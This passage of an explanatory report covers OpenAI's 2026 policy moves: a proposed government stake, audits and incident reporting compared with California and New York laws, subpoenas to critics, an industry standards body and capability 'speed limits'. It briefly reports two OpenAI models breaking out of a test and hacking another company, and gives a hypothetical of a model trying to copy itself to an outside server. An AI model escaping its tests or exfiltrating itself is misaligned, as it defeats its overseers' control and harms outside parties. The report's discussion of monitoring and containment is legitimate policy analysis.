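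Congress would probably have to approve a deal. The administration acquired its shares in the chipmaker Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and no similar law covers AI developers. Even if officials found a way to accept donated shares, they would need Congress to authorise regular payments from the Treasury to citizens. Axios mentions Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, as one way to distribute the shares. The law restricts these accounts to funds that track broad share indexes, so Congress would have to change it, and the accounts would still exclude adults.

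Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have announced an agreement by early December 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI had closed on $11 billion in new funding from other investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). On 1 December the round was still unfinished, and OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

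### About $7 a year each

A 5 percent stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion and is worth $62.5 billion at its latest valuation. The table divides various stakes among 340 million people and assumes the fund pays out 4 percent of its value each year. For Anthropic, it uses $1.5 trillion, the value Reuters says some investors put on the company in November.

| Stake | Value | Per person | Yearly payment |
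|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of OpenAI, latest valuation | $12.5 billion | about $37 | about $1.50 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI, March valuation | $42.6 billion | about $125 | about $5 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI, latest valuation | $62.5 billion | about $184 | about $7 |
| 5 percent each of OpenAI and Anthropic | $137.5 billion | about $404 | about $16 |
| 50 percent of OpenAI, latest valuation | $625 billion | about $1,838 | about $74 |

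Even $7 may be hard to pay at first. A young company that needs outside money to grow is unlikely to pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise cash. Selling a large block is difficult before a company lists on the stock market. The fund would also shrink in any year when the shares rose by less than the payout.

The payment would grow if OpenAI did, which is a good argument for owning shares instead of taking a fixed sum. A household that loses wages to AI would own a small part of what replaced them. But the payments would be small even in extreme cases, so the stake could supplement the safety net but not replace it. For a 5 percent stake to pay everyone $1,000 a year, OpenAI would have to be worth $170 trillion, or 136 times its latest valuation. Americans earn roughly $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries. For 5 percent stakes to replace a tenth of that, the companies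 in the fund would together have to be worth $600 trillion.

At today's valuations, even the 50 percent stakes that Sanders wants would replace little of anyone's wages. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic are together worth less than $1.4 trillion, which would pay each person about $162 a year.

### Does the offer cost OpenAI anything?

If OpenAI issued new shares until the government held 5 percent, every existing shareholder's portion would shrink by a twentieth. That sacrifice would be far larger than the research grants that came with the paper. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, held about 26 percent of it after a restructuring in October 2025, so perhaps a quarter of the gift would come from wealth already held for the public's benefit.

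OpenAI has not given up any equity yet. The plan depends on an act of Congress and on rivals giving the same percentage, so OpenAI can propose it without ever having to hand over a stake. If every developer did give 5 percent, OpenAI would lose no ground to its competitors.

Several investors in the AI industry told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had backed both Anthropic and OpenAI called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Investors in OpenAI would help pay for the gift, so they have a reason to dislike it. But they also know the company well, and they would probably be more enthusiastic if they expected the stake to bring OpenAI valuable favours.

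Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. OpenAI's recent fundraising lends this some support. EconoTimes reports that the company cut its target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected. But the cut came months after the July reports, and Altman first pitched the stake when money was easier to raise.

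A completed gift would be evidence of generosity only if OpenAI got little in return. A purely selfish company would make the same offer if it expected favours worth more than $62.5 billion.

### Would a government shareholder go easy on OpenAI?

Axios points out that a stake would give the government a "vested interest" whenever it considered limiting the release of an OpenAI model. Six days before the stake made headlines, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman against releasing the model without approval, so Altman was discussing a gift of shares with an official who was also deciding what OpenAI could sell. The delay didn't prompt the idea, which Altman had first raised more than a year earlier, but it gave OpenAI a new reason to want the administration's goodwill.

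The money alone probably wouldn't sway a government this large. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by 2 percent, the public stake would lose $1.25 billion, less than the federal government spends in two hours. The government already has a larger claim on successful companies through its 21 percent tax on their taxable profits, and few people think that corporate tax makes regulators lenient.

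The politics are more worrying, because a stake ties the president's reputation to a few named companies, whereas taxes apply to every company. A president who has promised to make voters rich from AI shares would find it awkward to announce a safety rule that makes the shares fall, especially if people could see the loss in their own accounts. Hale reports that Trump has argued Americans will like AI better if they benefit from its success. That is a reason to share the gains, but it also gives AI companies a reason to want the public as shareholders when Congress debates limits on them.

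The government's stake in Intel is the nearest precedent. In August 2025 the government converted CHIPS Act grants into 9.9 percent of the company at $20.47 a share, or about $8.9 billion. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400 percent, according to Axios, although other chip stocks had also soared. The stake was then worth more than $40 billion, about as much as 5 percent of OpenAI at the March valuation. But the Intel agreement included no plan for paying citizens. A government stake doesn't by itself share a company's gains with the public, so the lack of payout rules for OpenAI's gift matters as much as the gift's size.

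The Intel deal also supports the fear that a government stake would bring a company favours. Within days, Trump wrote on social media that he would help companies that made such deals with the United States. Around the same time, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. No report of the OpenAI talks mentions a comparable exchange, whether for model approvals or for faster permits to build data centres. Faster permits would be especially hard to trace to a stake, because the administration was already speeding them up for the whole industry.

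Intel's case is less useful for judging whether the government would rescue OpenAI. Intel was in trouble when the government invested, and Washington wanted a domestic chipmaker for national security, so it might have supported Intel without owning a share. The reported terms for OpenAI make a rescue somewhat less likely than an ordinary investment would, since the government would not have put in any money that it needed to protect. Lenders might still assume that Washington would not let a company fail when millions of voters owned part of it, and this assumption alone could lower OpenAI's borrowing costs. Before 2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed at low rates because lenders assumed the government would not let them fail, and it did eventually bail them out.

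In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark. Altman said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

A stake could also hurt companies outside the deal. David Sherman, a strategist at the computing network io.net, told Axios that it would give one AI company "a government stamp of approval" while smaller developers struggle to afford models and chips. Sherman's company competes with the large computing providers, but his concern is reasonable. If every leading developer gave the government a 5 percent stake, the government would no longer favour one of them over the others, but it would still profit when they beat newcomers.

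Norway shows that a state can own part of a company without being lenient toward it. It owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and still taxes oil profits at 78 percent, and separate ministries and agencies handle ownership, tax and safety. The United States could copy parts of this by putting non-voting shares in an independent fund and keeping the officials who approve models separate from it. Congress could also require the fund to sell most of its AI shares and buy a broad index, which would be closer to the diversified fund in OpenAI's paper than donated shares in a few AI developers. But the fund would struggle to sell its OpenAI shares before the company went public, so for the first months or years the government would still own the concentrated stake that causes the conflict.

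## The paper's safety proposals and OpenAI's record on binding laws

The remaining nine ideas in OpenAI's paper concern safety and public institutions. Several resemble parts of SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI lobbied Governor Newsom to veto in 2024. OpenAI has since endorsed other state laws, so its record on binding laws is mixed.

### Which of the nine would be compulsory?

The table follows OpenAI's one-line descriptions. "Probably" again marks a guess.

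| Idea | What it involves | Compulsory? | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Checks on a few highly capable models before and after release | Yes, at some future point | Probably a federal agency |
| Incident reporting | A system for telling authorities about failures, misuse and near misses | Unclear | Not stated |
| Containment playbooks | Shared plans for limiting harm from dangerous or uncontrolled AI | Probably not | Not stated |
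| Corporate governance | Company structures that build in accountability to the public | No, only encouraged | Probably boards and shareholders |
| Limits on government use | Legal and technical limits on how governments deploy AI | Yes, for governments | Probably courts and legislatures |
| Public input | Representative processes for shaping how AI systems behave | Unclear | Not stated |
| International network | AI institutes that share information and coordinate tests | Probably not | Not stated |
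| Safety systems | Tools and markets for preventing misuse, such as cyberattacks | No | Nobody |
| Trust stack | Ways to verify what an AI system produced or did | Unclear | Not stated |

Only the audits would clearly bind AI developers. The limits on government use would also be law, but they would bind officials.

OpenAI would require audits only for "a narrow set of highly capable models that pose national security risks". A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would presumably qualify, while most commercial chatbots would not. The cost to a developer depends on what counts as an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the term for verification of a developer's safety claims by outsiders with deep access to non-public information. It ranks audits in four levels, from a time-limited check of a system to continuous verification that could withstand attempts to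 deceive the auditors. Even the best outside assessments today lack features standard in older industries. OpenAI doesn't specify which level of audit it would require.

According to Salvaggio, OpenAI wants to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, and to develop auditing standards with national security agencies. CAISI would need a lot of strengthening. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reports that in 2026 CAISI hired a new head who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that senior administration officials fired that person within days.

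The reporting proposal includes near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, if a firewall stopped a model from copying itself to an outside server, nobody would be hurt, but other developers would want to know. Aviation regulators collect near-miss reports because crashes are too rare to learn enough from. OpenAI doesn't specify a deadline for reporting or a penalty for failing to report.

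Containment is the hardest of the nine proposals to carry out. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that someone has stolen or published. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the subject but doubted that OpenAI understood how hard containment would be. He quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said that OpenAI needed a better answer to losing control of a superintelligence than trying its best to contain it.

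OpenAI recommends that frontier developers become public benefit corporations, as it did itself. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. But in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty.

The paper's other proposals are even looser. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI could immediately create structured ways for the public to shape its models, without waiting for any government. The proposed international network would connect AI institutes, most of which have no power to stop a release. On government use of AI, thezvi agrees that limits are needed but asks what would happen if officials ignored them, since OpenAI seems content to supply the models anyway.

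Some critics object that OpenAI is asking for too much government. *Welcome to the Machine*, from the free-market think tank CEI, starts from the paper's call for new institutions and goes on to argue that schemes to control AI are tools for controlling society.

### SB 1047, provision by provision

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The table compares the final bill with the April paper.

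| Subject | SB 1047 | OpenAI's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | A yearly independent audit from 2026, with a redacted report for the public | Audits before and after release for a few models, in future |
| Incident reports | A report to the state attorney general within 72 hours | A reporting system with no stated deadline |
| Safety protocols | A written plan and a shutdown capability before training; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Testing by developers, and shared plans for containing dangerous models |
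| Whistleblowers | A ban on retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | Not among the nine ideas |
| Public computing | Planning for CalCompute, a state-backed computing cluster | Affordable access to AI, and AI-enabled laboratories |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties tied to training costs | Not specified |

OpenAI's proposals match SB 1047 most closely on audits. They are stricter in one respect, because auditors would examine models before release, whereas SB 1047's auditors would have checked once a year whether a developer was complying with the law. The two are less alike on public computing than Salvaggio suggests. CalCompute would have given researchers and start-ups computing power of their own, while the "Right to AI" could amount to subsidies for commercial models.

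The largest difference is that SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. None of OpenAI's nine ideas resembles this ban, which was the part of the bill most likely to keep a developer's product off the market.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the company's opposition in an August 2024 letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* summarises his argument that the bill threatened AI's growth and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon also argued that rules for frontier models affect national security and competitiveness, so they should come from the federal government rather than a patchwork of state laws.

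The argument that people would leave California is weak. As Wiener replied, SB 1047 would have applied to any developer that offered its models in the state, wherever the developer was based, so a company could not have escaped the bill by moving to Texas.

The argument for federal oversight is better, and OpenAI had already made it in May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency to license the most capable models, with independent audits. Federal testers can also see classified intelligence about weapons that a state attorney general cannot. A company could therefore want federal audits and sincerely oppose audits required by California.

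But this resolves only part of the contradiction. Congress had no comparable bill close to passage in 2024, so the choice was between SB 1047 and no binding audits at all. Wiener also complained that Kwon's letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. OpenAI has since endorsed several state laws, including one with audits, so it does not oppose all state regulation. Either the company changed its mind as models improved, or it objected to the content of SB 1047 more than Kwon acknowledged in the letter.

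Newsom gave different reasons for the veto. He wrote that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California tried again with SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute. It does not require audits or ban risky releases.

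SB 53 also has much smaller penalties, at up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, that is up to $100 million.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 while it was before the legislature, although Anthropic did. In August 2025 Lehane wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so a law written that way would have added little to its existing obligations.

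New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than SB 53's. OpenAI expressed support for the law around the time Hochul signed it. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, which Brockman helps to fund, was campaigning against the law's sponsor, Alex Bores.

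OpenAI now lists both laws among those it has supported. This overstates its support for SB 53, which came after the dispute over the bill had ended.

### Subpoenas to critics

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was a central figure behind SB 53 and led Encode's scrutiny of OpenAI's restructuring. Goldman reported that Calvin has accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill and of using its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext for targeting critics.

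The accusation concerns a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. In October 2025, after Newsom signed SB 53, Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had served him with one from OpenAI at dinner time that August. It demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had issued it in Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from nonprofit control. Other nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring also received subpoenas, including the Midas Project, a watchdog that had taken no part in the lawsuit.

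Kwon replied publicly that Encode's brief supporting Musk's side raised fair questions about who was funding Encode, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode denies that Musk funds it. Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

Kwon's reply explains why OpenAI asked about Musk's money, but does much less to explain why the company wanted messages about SB 53, unless OpenAI suspected Musk of backing that work too. No public evidence proves that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, but answering a large company's lawyers takes money and time that a small nonprofit would otherwise spend on its campaigns. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote at the time that "this doesn't seem great".

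Even so, Calvin told Goldman that the April paper's ideas on audits, incident reporting and government use were good and that the paper improved on vaguer predecessors. On X, Calvin was harsher and challenged OpenAI to prove its sincerity through actions that required sacrifice. Adrien Ecoffet, the researcher who had worked on the paper, accepted that "at this stage these are just words", in an exchange that thezvi reproduces.

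### What OpenAI has endorsed since April

OpenAI took a firmer position in its June policy agenda, backing SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a similar bill from Illinois. It also asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, and supported preempting state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. The features it praised in the state laws included whistleblower protection, which was missing from the nine ideas in April. But OpenAI still listed incident reporting among the "more ambitious ideas" for the future, even though SB 53 already required it.

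OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) came out on the same day and sets out the federal plan in three parts: a national framework based on the state laws, a stronger CAISI, and wider preparation across government. The blogger thezvi, who had dismissed the April paper as a public relations stunt, called the blueprint's priorities "an excellent start" in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He particularly liked the choice of CAISI over the National Security Agency as the main overseer.

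OpenAI supported state laws within limits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued in July for "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt. He wanted these laws to require published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Illinois had added the audits, which the California and New York laws lacked. Lehane warned against "policy creep" beyond these requirements and wanted states to leave national security risks to federal experts. Leaving those risks to federal experts would rule out much of SB 1047, which mainly concerned weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

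Later that month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. Safety experts said OpenAI's voluntary rules may have required it to pause the models' development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

By September Lehane was more urgent, calling for mandatory national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) and writing that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's requests, including independent assessment and mandatory pre-release evaluations. Lehane also proposed that developers notify any organisation whose systems their models break into during testing.

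In the same post Lehane endorsed four California bills, and admitted that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. By Lehane's own descriptions, they would affect OpenAI very differently:

- SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence.
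- SB 1119 would require risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines for producing it follow federal screening standards.

Only SB 1119 clearly puts duties on a company like OpenAI. SB 813 and AB 1405 would make audits easier to require later, and AB 1864 regulates a different industry. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI did not have to use much influence to get them there. Its support could still matter, since SB 1047 had also passed the legislature when OpenAI asked Newsom to veto it.

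The Illinois bill is better evidence of a change, because its audits would apply to OpenAI's own models. OpenAI also supports audits in a bill Massachusetts is considering. It now backs the kind of state requirements it opposed in 2024, though they don't include SB 1047's ban on risky releases.

### A standards body with Anthropic and Google

Lehane's September post also promised voluntary standards for the industry, "with or without government support". The plan came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis wanted a US-led body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money because testing needs expensive staff and computing power.

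On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks had started before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September. By the end of the month the project was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

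The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. It has that power because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. A purely voluntary AI body would have neither mandatory membership nor government backing. If it told OpenAI to delay releasing an AI model, OpenAI could leave, and a developer that had never joined could release a similar one.

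Meta might be one such developer. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against the idea. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest, but his concern is legitimate because tests that cost tens of millions of dollars would be a small expense for Google and might be prohibitive for Cohere. An agreement between competitors to hold back products could also break antitrust law unless Congress allowed it.

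Lehane wrote that industry standards would complement federal law, not replace it. The standards could still weaken the case for a law if legislators decided that the companies were already handling the problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman had said OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, while stressing that pacing is different from stopping.

### "Speed limits"

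Two days before the midterm elections, Lehane described OpenAI's next campaign to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*. The company would propose mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems and lobby Congress for them more aggressively. Lehane called these safeguards "speed limits". His team had been stockpiling new and repackaged proposals since August.

The main proposal since then came on 22 November from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He suggested that developers agree on common limits to their models' capabilities and not cross them until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone could be a replacement for today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once the industry reached it, developers could move on to the next limit.

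According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural. This measure is attractive because it doesn't require guessing in advance which dangerous skill a model will acquire.

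Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that a limit on log-perplexity per token depends on how a model divides text into pieces, called tokens. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.7 per token, the second has 0.5, and would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.68 even though it was no better. Measuring per character on an agreed set of texts would fix this. Pachocki also allowed for other measurements, so the objection affects the limit's design more than the principle.

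The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026) that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it might take effect. A limit just beyond OpenAI's current models could delay its next product, while one well beyond them would not restrict it for now. The same article reports that Pachocki thinks AI could begin to accelerate its own development as early as 2027. Altman endorsed the proposal and called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time.

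Pachocki's proposal is also weaker than what Lehane had announced, because Pachocki asked for an industry standard that developers commit to rather than mandatory safeguards. Congress could turn such a standard into law, but it would need to choose a numerical threshold, an agency to measure compliance and a penalty for crossing the threshold.

OpenAI has backed specific state bills but does not appear to have endorsed a specific federal one as of early December 2026. It came closest in July, when Lehane called a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that raised safety standards, and that Congress should act before it adjourned. The new Congress takes over on 3 January.

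## How the paper was promoted, and how readers judged its purpose

In April OpenAI was promoting ideas rather than a bill, so it needed journalists, researchers and officials to take up those ideas. It offered them an interview with Altman, an online event, an inbox for comments, research money and an invitation to its new office in Washington.

### The launch and the inbox

According to Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, the first outlet to report on the paper was Axios, a news site with many readers in government. In an interview with Axios, Altman compared the paper's ideas to the New Deal, the programme of public works, labour law and social insurance that President Franklin Roosevelt began in 1933. Altman and colleagues discussed the paper at an online event, and OpenAI posted it on its events site, the OpenAI Forum, on 8 April.

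On 6 April, the day the paper came out, The New Yorker published an 18-month investigation of OpenAI that questioned Altman's trustworthiness, including on AI safety. Goldman mentioned it in the second paragraph of a story about the paper. There is no evidence that OpenAI picked the date to compete with the article. OpenAI's staff had worked on the paper for months, so the article can't be the reason they wrote it. But magazines usually check facts with the people they investigate, so OpenAI probably knew an article was coming.

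The inbox received more than 400 responses in about nine weeks. OpenAI had promised to organise the feedback, but does not appear to have published any responses or revised the paper. In August, OpenAI wrote that more than 400 people and organisations had answered its call for grant proposals. If the two figures overlap, many of the responses were requests for money rather than comments on the ideas.

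### Who got the grants

OpenAI's application page, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), accepted applications from 12 May to 28 June. Applicants had to name a proposal in the paper that their work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". Critics could therefore apply, but only to criticise one of the paper's proposals. An economist who thought the best remedy was to break up the largest AI companies would have had to present that as a challenge to a proposal such as the wealth fund.

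The 14 winners share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to another $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. $25 million, 25 times the cash total. OpenAI named every winner but did not publish how much each one gets.

The American recipients come from across the political spectrum, as Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, pointed out. They include the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute, which has ties to centrist Democrats and publicised the award itself. Several projects go well beyond the United States:

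- The Centre for European Policy Studies will examine who gains from AI productivity in Europe, and compare the EU with the United States.
- The European Centre for International Political Economy will turn the "Right to AI" into a practical framework and compare ways of spreading ownership, including social wealth funds.
- The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control, and decide which signs should trigger a response from companies and governments.
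- Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will use AI agents to simulate how households respond to government payments.
- A public hospital in São Paulo will test a prototype that organises patients' records.

No union is among the recipients, and no project summary mentions audits of AI developers, collective bargaining or a four-day week. At least three projects study ideas that could help OpenAI. Two are on the "Right to AI", which could increase demand for its products, and one, by the Abundance Institute, is on how states can expand electricity supply for data centres, which could ease its power shortage. The main exception is the Tax Foundation's study, which covers taxes that OpenAI might have to pay.

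### The Workshop in Washington

OpenAI also promised to hold discussions at its "Workshop" in Washington, due to open in May. The office was already planned nine months before the paper, when Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*, described it as both a policy hub and a product showroom. Lehane said then that "our technology is our best advocate, our best educator, our best lobbyist". OpenAI hoped to use the office to win government customers as well as shape regulation, and one of the two people chosen to run it, Joe Larson, came from the defence company Anduril.

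The Workshop covers about 14,500 square feet of the Gallup Building, near the Capitol. Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom For Power Brokers* (2026) describes a floor with few desks, many meeting rooms, and stations where officials can try OpenAI's tools.

OpenAI usually leaves the venue out of its event listings, so it is hard to tell what has happened there since. In October it held in-person events on biodefence, cybersecurity for state and local government, teenagers' use of AI, and AI tools for election polling, all listed in US East Coast time. It also advertised *ChatGPT 201 For Midterms* (2026), a class in Washington for journalists covering an election in which Brockman was a major donor. None of the Forum's event titles from July to December mentions taxes, benefits or a wealth fund. OpenAI may have discussed those subjects in private meetings, but its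 public programme has mostly been about how to use AI.

### Money for think tanks, researchers and campaigners

Other AI companies also fund outside research. Google runs fellowships that place researchers in its teams, and Microsoft and Meta fund academic partnerships and grants, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's funding is larger than the policy grants. According to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*, the foundation gave $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits in its first round of grants after taking that name in October 2025, and has committed $25 billion to health research and reducing AI risks.

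Most of this funding is public knowledge, and a grant doesn't prove that the recipient changed its views. The usual worry is about what recipients avoid saying. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with a team of antitrust researchers about two months after its leader, Barry Lynn, had praised a European fine on Google. Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. New America denied that Google was the reason. No similar dispute over OpenAI's policy grants appears to have become public, but the funded projects have only just begun.

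Geoff Mulgan, a former British government adviser, argues in *The AI distraction machine* (2026) that companies do damage by diverting attention. He says they fund university centres for AI ethics, but never for governance, and so draw talented people away from work on enforceable rules. OpenAI's grants fit this only partly, because they do pay for work on governance, including taxes and benefits, though OpenAI wrote the list of topics.

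Funding can also reach experts indirectly. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that a supposedly independent United Nations panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A rule that made experts declare only money from the companies themselves would have missed these donors.

The clearest case of poor disclosure involves children's safety. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, announced a joint California ballot measure on chatbots. The measure would have required age checks, parental controls and independent audits, and would have banned advertising aimed at children. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigned for these rules, and was still its only funder in April.

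The coalition asked child-safety groups around the country to endorse its proposals. Futurism reported that organisers said they had no indication that OpenAI had founded, funded and directed the coalition. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quoted one nonprofit leader as describing "a very grimy feeling". Both outlets were relaying the same San Francisco Standard investigation, so they don't corroborate each other.

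OpenAI had disclosed its role to the state. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed on 22 January, gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a second sponsor. Anyone could have looked this up, but a small charity deciding whether to sign a letter would have had little reason to search campaign finance records. "Secret" is therefore a fair word for what the recruits described, even though OpenAI's role was on the public record.

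Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, signed the filing. She had also defended the subpoenas OpenAI sent to its critics, telling The Decoder that the main goal was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". OpenAI was entitled to ask, but would have been more persuasive if its own coalition had disclosed its funders to potential allies.

In March a group of advocacy organisations had written to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, said the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By August OpenAI (2026) was writing to Newsom in support of SB 1119, the legislature's own bill on chatbots and children.

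### From the Red Flag Act to the New Deal

OpenAI described government's role differently in *AI in America*, the Economic Blueprint it published in January 2025, fifteen months before the April paper. The blueprint begins with Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person with a flag to walk ahead of every motor vehicle and limited speeds to 4 miles per hour. America built roads instead and came to dominate the car industry. *AI in America* uses this comparison to argue that government should clear the way for AI. The comparison is a little unfair to the British, since Parliament wrote the act for heavy steam engines two decades before anyone sold a petrol car.

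In March 2025, Lehane (2025) sent proposals to the White House for its AI Action Plan. The submission opens with a quotation from Trump. In it, Lehane warns that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He counts 781 state AI bills that year and asks for relief from them. Fortune (2025) observed that Altman had often asked for regulation, but that OpenAI now wanted protection from it.

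| Subject | January 2025 | March 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to act now | Investors might choose China | China aims to lead by 2030 | Superintelligence is approaching |
| Historical model | The car and the national highway | Steam, electricity and printing | The Progressive Era and the New Deal |
| Effect on jobs | Tens of thousands of new skilled-trade jobs | Hundreds of thousands of jobs from infrastructure | Some jobs and whole industries disrupted |
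| Safety testing | A voluntary pathway | "Purely voluntary" cooperation | Compulsory audits for a few models |
| State laws | Preemption for companies that cooperate | The same, with SB 1047 as an example | Preemption requested two months later, in June |
| Energy | Much more, with government help | Much more, with government help | Much more, with government help |

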